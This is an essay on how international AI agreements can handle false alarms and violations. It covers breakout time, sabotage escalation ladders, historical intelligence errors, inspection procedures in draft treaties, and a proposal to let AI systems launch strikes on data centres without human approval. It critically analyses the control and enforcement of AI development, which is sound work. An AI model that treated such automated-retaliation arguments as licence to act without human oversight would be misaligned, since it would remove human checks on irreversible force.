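The chips and algorithms that would let a violator break out quickly would also let everyone else move quickly. If a country could break out in two weeks, a false alarm could start a race that lasts about two weeks, leaving almost no time for the accused to prove its innocence or for its rival to stop. A short breakout time is therefore not a clear reason to act on weaker evidence, even though a missed violation leaves less time to recover.

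If a shorter breakout time doubles the losses from both false alarms and missed violations, the threshold for acting stays the same. The shorter time also leaves governments no time for a second test, so they will decide on poorer evidence.

States with what Jervis calls "a margin of time and error" need not act on the first ambiguous sign of a threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions, because the sea protected it. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and might have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs much earlier. The argument over the hydrogen bomb also depended on whether the United States had such a margin. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe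 "all but certain".

An AI agreement with a long breakout time would put its members in Britain's position. If the agreement let that time shrink to days, they would be in Austria's position, and the agreement would be dangerous even if none of them were aggressive.

### Sabotage and attack by mistake

A government that believes it has found a violation may attack the project instead of joining a race. Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposed system of sabotage threats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying, then moves to covert interference in training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

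This arrangement requires no treaty or agreed finding. A state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes" that its project poses an unacceptable risk, so the most suspicious rival decides whether to sabotage it. Suppose five rivals each have a 5% chance a year of wrongly concluding that a harmless project is dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does so is 23%. If they all relied on the same intelligence, the chance would be closer to 5%, but they would all make the same mistake.

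A false alarm does less harm on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. If a saboteur corrupts a harmless training run, the developer may lose a few weeks of work, and nobody dies. However, secrecy prevents the mistake from being corrected, because a government that doesn't know it is suspected can't offer to clear itself. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, this situation produces lasting conflict.

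Covert sabotage creates a second kind of false alarm. Training runs are unpredictable and chips fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues say would help an attacker hide sabotage. For the same reason, a country whose run failed by accident might conclude that its rival had attacked it, and retaliate. Because states could misread one another, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make their escalation ladders clear in advance, put data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that a rival can distinguish a dangerous project from a service for ordinary customers.

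None of this would repair a mistake on the upper rungs or undo the mutual destruction of data centres under Plan A. After a false alarm, that destruction would wreck much of two economies to stop a breakout that nobody had attempted.

### Three alarms that turned out to be wrong

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and in 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in the 1960 election. Satellite photographs then showed that the gap did not exist, and by September 1961 the official estimate was 10 to 25 launchers, which was probably still too high.

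The missile gap was an intelligence error, not a finding of violation, because no agreement limited missiles at the time. But it helped justify a large American build-up. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union was building hundreds of its own. The false estimate explains only part of the American build-up, because the Kennedy administration continued it after learning that the gap did not exist.

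The suspicion about Kumchang-ri did arise under an agreement, the Agreed Framework of 1994, in which North Korea froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. In August 1998, American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies had found a huge underground site at Kumchang-ri, where they suspected North Korea was building a secret reactor or a plant to extract plutonium. Congress threatened to cut off the money for fuel oil. The United States asked to visit the site, and North Korea at first demanded $300 million in return.

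American officials entered the site in May 1999 and found a large complex of empty tunnels poorly suited to either purpose. The United States never made a formal finding of violation, and the agreement survived. Settling the matter took nine months and much diplomacy. Washington also increased its food aid around that time, though officials denied that it was payment for the visit.

The deal that froze North Korea's plutonium programme did not survive the next accusation, which was largely right. In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea over a secret programme to enrich uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its plutonium plants. In 2006 it tested a bomb. The suspicion had a real basis, since American scientists saw a working enrichment plant in 2010, although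 US intelligence had become less sure of how far the programme had advanced by 2002. But the response ended the freeze on plutonium, which was the quicker route to a bomb. The earlier visit to Kumchang-ri had cleared only one site, not the whole country, but the 2002 case shows that acting on a true finding can also end badly.

Iraq in 2003 is the most damaging of the three cases. After the 1991 war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under inspection. The inspectors left in 1998. In October 2002, US intelligence concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The evidence included aluminium tubes supposedly for centrifuges, an alleged attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and an Iraqi defector's account of mobile germ laboratories.

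Inspectors returned that November. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that the documents about Niger were forgeries. The chief UN weapons inspector said the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Their own investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. About 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

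In November 2002 the Security Council had declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, mainly for failing to cooperate and account for its past weapons. But the claim that Iraq still had such weapons was the American and British governments' own judgment, and the inspectors did not confirm it. Iraq had also made itself look guilty by secretly destroying most of its banned weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records. Because inspectors had missed so much before 1991, many officials were ready to believe they were doing so again.

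Inspectors were at work in both North Korea and Iraq, so access alone does not explain why Kumchang-ri ended better than Iraq. The United States waited for the result in North Korea but had largely made up its mind about Iraq. These cases can't show how often false alarms happen, because they were chosen as famous mistakes. They do suggest that the harm from a false alarm depends more on what governments do before checking than on how wrong the original estimate was.

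### Whether a false alarm can be corrected

Whether a government can undo the harm from a false alarm depends on how it responded. Critics of the argument reply that it can apologise for a false alarm, while nobody can undo a lost race. An apology may be enough after a mistaken demand for a visit, but not after a mistaken invasion. Restarting AI development falls between the two. A government can order its companies to stop again, but they will keep what they have learned, and the rival will probably have restarted too. Plan A's long pause comes when AI is already about as capable as top human experts, with a large stock of chips ready to run it, so even a few weeks of restarted development might go too far to reverse.

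So the demand for strong evidence applies most strongly to racing and attacking. The argument gives governments no reason to wait for proof before asking questions, because asking does little harm and may be how they get the proof.

### Violators can exploit patience

A state that knows its rivals want strong evidence can keep them from ever quite having it by disputing each sign, offering innocent explanations and negotiating for months over the terms of a visit. Soviet officials kept the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak in dispute for more than a decade. Fear of an unnecessary conflict can also distort a state's judgment of its rival. Jervis argues that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War. They dealt with an aggressor using a policy suited to an insecure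 neighbour.

How much this matters depends on breakout time. If a covert project needs 14 years, governments can spend a year arguing about a suspicious building, and they have some reason to expect that inspectors with strong powers will find proof. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews three kinds of nuclear agreement and finds that the strongest widely used inspection system of each kind has had no known major failure. Weaker predecessors missed serious violations, including Iraq's. The record may make the strong systems look better than they are, since undiscovered violations would not appear in it and the systems faced only a few known attempts. If breakout takes two weeks, however, governments that must gather evidence for months before acting will respond too late.

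*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous to everyone that, once leaders understood this, the prospect of a race might be enough to keep them to an agreement. Violations would then be rare, most alarms would be false, and it would usually be right to wait before responding. But the leaders most likely to cheat are those who don't accept that the race is so dangerous, and an agreement has to deal with them too.

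### Clear violations that governments tolerate

Governments may not respond to a violation even when they have strong evidence of it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outwards, because a radar further inland could help guide a missile defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres inside Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites. The United States publicly accused it of a violation but stayed in the treaty, which many members of Congress and allied governments wanted to keep. Soviet leaders stopped construction in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down.

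Critics had long complained that this sort of tolerance was built into American policy. *The Verification Issue*, an advocacy paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that officials in the 1970s relaxed their standards by assuming that violations would be irrational or too small to matter. If governments already tend to overlook violations that are inconvenient to confront, telling them to fear false alarms may give them another excuse to do so.

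Krasnoyarsk is a better example of patience than of neglect, though. The United States accused the Soviet Union publicly and repeatedly. The radar was years from operating and could not have defended the Soviet Union by itself, so waiting did the Americans little harm. The treaty lasted until they withdrew from it in 2002. By Nitze's test, they still had plenty of time to respond. A government that used the same approach against an open AI breakout might still be protesting when the breakout succeeded.

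### Accusations in bad faith

Some accusers will know that their evidence is weak. A government that wants to leave an agreement may accuse its rival so that the rival gets blamed for the collapse, and domestic opponents of the agreement may exaggerate real doubts. Daley describes how opponents of a complete nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was, and opponents chose the assumptions that made it look easiest. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with hidden chips or more efficient algorithms. A high standard of evidence would make a false accusation harder to defend in public, but it could not keep a government in an agreement it had already decided to leave.

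## Responses that reduce the cost of both errors

A government that can only ignore an alarm or end the agreement runs a large risk of either missing a violation or ending a sound agreement over a false alarm. Milder responses let it act on weak evidence without destroying a sound agreement, and save harsh responses for strong evidence. Several proposals for AI agreements include such steps but differ over who can start each one and how quickly.

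### A threshold for each step

Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors might respond to ambiguous findings. The inspectors would first ask for clarification. They could then look more closely at the suspicious site or staff, and later ask to see information that the rules normally protect. In an extreme case, they could demand that the other side switch off some or all of its data centres while they investigate. Governments could also impose sanctions, restart their own AI development and, finally, use force.

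Each response has its own action threshold, which depends on the harm it does to a complying state and the harm it prevents if the state is cheating. The harm prevented includes any that the response helps governments prevent later, for example by acting on what inspectors find. The losses in the table are invented, on a scale where restarting against a complying rival is a loss of 100.

| Response | Harm if the rival is complying | Harm prevented if it is cheating | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the step before above |
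|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | 0.05 | 5 | 1% | – |
| Request for data | 0.3 | 15 | 2% | 2% |
| Short-notice inspection | 2 | 40 | 5% | 6% |
| Temporary freeze of the suspect site | 10 | 55 | 15% | 35% |
| Sanctions | 30 | 60 | 33% | 80% |
| Restart of AI development | 100 | 70 | 59% | 88% |
| Force | 600 | 80 | 88% | 98% |

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating. On average, an inspection would prevent 4 points of harm and cause 1.8, so it is worth ordering. A restart is not worth ordering, because it would prevent 7 points of harm and cause 90.

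The last column shows that a harsh response needs more evidence when a milder one is available. A government whose only option was to restart would do so at 59%. With the whole ladder it would wait until 88%, because a restart does far more harm than sanctions and prevents only slightly more. It would also start asking questions at 1%, so it would be less likely to miss a violation as well. (Sanctions come before a restart here because a government can lift them, while its laboratories can't forget what they learned during a restart.)

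An inspection also changes how suspicious the government should be. With the 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate used earlier, a clear result lowers suspicion from 10% to 1%, and an alarm raises it from 10% to 67%. According to the table, 67% is enough to justify freezing the site but not imposing sanctions. A second, independent alarm would raise suspicion to 97%, which would justify a restart but still not the use of force.

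A violator might exploit the ladder by committing many small breaches, each of which justifies only a query. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous breaches, or penalties that apply only some of the time, so that such breaches don't add up to a large, unpenalized violation. A complying state would occasionally be penalized too, so the penalties would have to be small.

Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access. The parties would then have less to improvise in a crisis, but a violator could also work out the exact consequences of each breach.

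### Automatic inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site where someone suspects a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that six include such visits. Usually a state has to ask for one, which means publicly doubting another state's word. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed its members to request challenge inspections since 1997, but none did in its first 25 years.

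Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on a database of 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, June 2026). They note that challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected state has a great power as its patron. They propose a permanent network to monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly in compute use would automatically trigger an inspection, even if no government was willing to accuse another.

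An automatic trigger could also make false alarms less damaging. If both sides can see the reading that triggered an inspection, the inspected state knows why inspectors have come and has less reason to suspect a hostile motive. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, shared knowledge of this kind lets two peaceful countries recover from a mistake.

The main drawback is frequent needless inspections. With a 5% false-alarm rate, monthly reviews of a hundred complying data centres would trigger about 60 a year. MIRI's draft agreement allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If all hundred sites were in one country, staying within that limit would require a false-alarm rate below 1.7%. For a test with the same trade-off as the uranium accounting described earlier, this would lower the share of violations each review catches from 90% to 79%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues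 leave calibrating the triggers to later work.

They also expect inspectors to be hard to hire. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Each visit also gives inspectors a chance to learn secrets. Daley warns that checks on compute could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its chips and which sites are used for national security work.

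Sending a request for data before sending inspectors would reduce the harm from both false alarms and missed violations, because many odd readings will have ordinary explanations. But the request can be triggered automatically only at a monitored site. For a covert project, somebody would usually still have to make the accusation.

### Inspections, disputes and force in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, has the most complete procedures. A state with a concern notifies the other state, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the council agrees, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people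 and vehicles leaving it. If the council agreed at once, inspectors could arrive on about the sixth day.

The weak point is that the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. A treaty could also discourage states from refusing inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest defining a failure to cooperate as a violation in itself, and perhaps presuming that the state has something to hide.

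By contrast, a member may take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, without the council's permission if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and say when it will stop. The council reviews the action afterwards, and other members promise not to retaliate.

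A suspected state could therefore veto an inspection that might clear it but not an airstrike, which seems backwards. Scher and colleagues note that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, and they hope deadlines of hours and days will persuade members to wait for a ruling. A country whose data centres had been bombed by mistake might not feel bound by its promise not to retaliate.

The draft provides better intermediate responses at declared sites. If inspectors can't establish that chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off until inspectors can, even if nobody has alleged a violation. According to MIRI's summary, the agreement's technical body can also pause an approved training run if it finds something alarming, and its director can tighten the training limits for up to 30 days before needing the council's approval. If an alarm is false, the owners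 of the chips lose computing time.

### Tighter standards as breakout time falls

A fixed deadline for inspectors goes out of date as chips accumulate, so Gan concludes that a long agreement needs an earlier restart, additional safeguards or a standard that changes with the date. A changing standard gives inspectors fewer chances to catch a violation, so they must accept more false alarms at each one, an effect that Gan's model does not include.

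The table shows how large this drawback could be. It again assumes a test with the same trade-off as uranium accounting, but this time the reviews are monthly and independent, and inspectors want a 95% chance of catching a violation before breakout.

| Reviews before breakout | Detection needed at each review | False-alarm rate at each review | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
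| 12 | 22% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 78% | 1.5% | 16% |
| 1 | 95% | 10% | 71% |

In Gan's main example, the time available falls from 12 months to under six after two years, which would put inspectors in the second row. The harm there is still small, but it becomes serious when there is time for only one or two reviews. A 71% chance of a needless restart each year would probably end the agreement within a year or two, while the same chance of a needless data request would be a nuisance. Governments can therefore tighten the standard much further if the first response to an alarm is mild.

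They could also hold reviews more often. With five months until breakout, a review every 12 days would restore the original twelve chances, and the risk of a false alarm would be only about 0.3% a year. Baker and colleagues estimate that making detection several times faster raises its cost by roughly the same factor, and that beyond some point the extra speed has little value. If officials need days to ask for an explanation and discuss the answer, finding the anomaly a few hours sooner hardly helps. Frequent readings of the same meter are also less likely to be independent.

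A schedule of tightening standards may be awkward to negotiate, because each country would have to accept more intrusive checks every year even though its own conduct had not changed. Setting the dates and standards when the agreement begins would at least show that the extra checks were not an accusation.

### Lower limits and early talks

Lower limits on chips or capability would give governments more time to investigate. An open breakout in 2033 would take about two weeks by the arithmetic in Forethought's critique of Plan A, or about ten weeks if the world had a tenth as many chips by then. Ten weeks would be enough for a query, an inspection and a second independent test. A target breakout time, like the one in the September 2026 proposal, would have a similar effect by limiting capability.

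This reduces both errors, but it restricts everyone, whether or not anybody cheats. Under the tenfold cut, hospitals, companies and safety researchers would lose nine tenths of the computing power they could otherwise have used. MIRI's draft takes a milder approach, letting the council cap yearly chip production so that owners can replace old chips but not build up a stockpile. If the chips and the industry that makes them were dismantled, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted people to keep benefiting from existing AI.

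Talking early has far fewer drawbacks. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss compliance with their arms treaties in private. The Soviet side complained that shelters American crews had put over missile silos during construction hid the silos from satellites. The Americans denied any violation but later made the shelters smaller. The AI incident channel that the United States announced in September 2026 could serve a similar purpose if both governments staff it with people who understand the technology.

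MIRI's summary recommends secure links between senior AI and cybersecurity officials well before any treaty limits training. The two countries would also notify each other of major training runs in advance, so a declared run would cause less alarm. A violator can still lie over these links or use them to delay a response. The state that raises a concern may also have to reveal how it learned about the suspicious site.

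### Disputes under Plan A

Plan A has detailed arrangements for destroying both sides' data centres, but few for settling disputes before that point. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, takes an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

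The critique's objection is that countries sign agreements largely to replace this kind of contest with rules, as they did with the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. Before putting much of its economy within a rival's reach, a government would also want to know how it could resolve a dispute.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had made the right choice. The author offered to adopt a better system if someone could design one, but argued that even if governments had to muddle through case by case, open research and the threat of mutual destruction would be a significant improvement on having no deal. The critic answered that the lack of procedures would make the deal harder to sign. The critic's point seems stronger, since the deal can improve on having no deal only if governments accept it.

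The gap may also be hard to fill. The critic suspects that no tie-breaking rule would be acceptable to both Washington and Beijing. The World Trade Organization is a less encouraging model than it first appears, because its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

Governments might find it easier to agree on what happens during a dispute than to settle the dispute itself. For example, they could forbid companies to use a disputed method until both governments approve it. Neither president would then have to make threats to stop a method that looked dangerous. A government could misuse this rule to delay a rival's harmless work, so the agreement would have to limit the number of objections, much as MIRI's draft limits inspections.

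### Automatic retaliation

Letting AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval, as Davidson suggests for Plan A, would save the time leaders spend deciding. If breakout takes 14 hours and a cabinet takes three days to decide, its decision comes too late to prevent it.

Supporters of this idea have to account for false alarms such as the one on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because the system was new and he doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

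Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have concluded that the alarm was false. The incident still shows the value of having someone who can question whether an alarm makes sense. A capable AI system could also assess this, and might do it better than a tired officer, but it would have less evidence. Real missiles would have appeared on Soviet ground radar within minutes, which gave Petrov's superiors a second check. The critique of Plan A argues that the start of an AI breakout has no comparably clear sign, and compares it to learning of a missile launch from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing.

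Whether automation is worthwhile depends on how often the systems would attack by mistake. Suppose two countries each have one system, and each system has a 1% chance a year of attacking by mistake. Over ten years, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 18%. Suppose also that the chance of a real breakout attempt in that time is 10%, and that automation raises the chance of stopping it from 30% to 90%. The chance of a successful breakout then falls from 7% to 1%. Ignoring the damage from justified attacks, automation is worthwhile only if a successful breakout is at least three times as bad as destroying the data centres by mistake. If the error rate is 0.1% a year, the chance of a mistaken attack falls to 2%, and a successful breakout need only be a third as bad.

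Showing that a system was that reliable would be very hard. Even 3,000 years of operation without a mistake would give only 95% confidence that the true error rate was below 0.1% a year. Engineers could simulate thousands of years of operation, but only with errors they had thought of, and they might not have thought of sunlight on clouds. Friedman raises a concern beyond accidents in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that deliberately vulnerable data centres could invite pre-emptive attacks, sabotage or hasty destruction during a false alarm. A state that depended less on computing than its rival might fake a violation to set off the exchange.

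For tools that can enforce as well as verify, Baker and colleagues recommend the opposite safeguard, requiring several parties to approve any action. This would prevent many mistakes, but the accused state must not be one of those parties, and even the others might take too long to approve an action.

Automating only the freeze would keep most of the speed. A system that detected an anomaly could withhold Plan A's "continue" messages for a day while people investigated. A false alarm would then mean losing a day of computing instead of much of two economies. A violator might have disabled the shutdown beforehand, but chips that kept running without permission would be far better evidence of cheating than the original anomaly. People would still have to decide quickly whether to bomb the chips, but they would be much less likely to do it by mistake.

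### When breakout takes days

Even the fastest deadlines in MIRI's draft are too slow for the breakout Davidson fears in 2040. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, but the breakout would take 14 hours. If a breakout took two weeks, and inspectors arrived on the sixth day and needed four more days to reach a conclusion, governments would have four days to respond.

A step that comes too late prevents no harm, so no level of suspicion justifies relying on it. If the first three steps in the table were too slow, a government with a 10% suspicion would ignore an alarm that it would otherwise have answered with an inspection, because even a freeze requires 15%. At 20%, it would freeze the site immediately and investigate afterwards. A freeze can still work when breakout is short, because it stops the violator's progress while the slower steps go ahead. Without a freeze,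 the government would again have to choose between doing nothing and a response that would probably end the agreement.

Governments have to prepare these options years before an alarm, by fitting chips with a shutdown mechanism or keeping the stock of chips small, so that they have time to respond when one comes.

A freeze doesn't help against a covert project, because governments can't switch off a site they haven't found. But if the project takes years, as most estimates for a small stock of hidden chips suggest, governments that suspect it have time for every step of the ladder.
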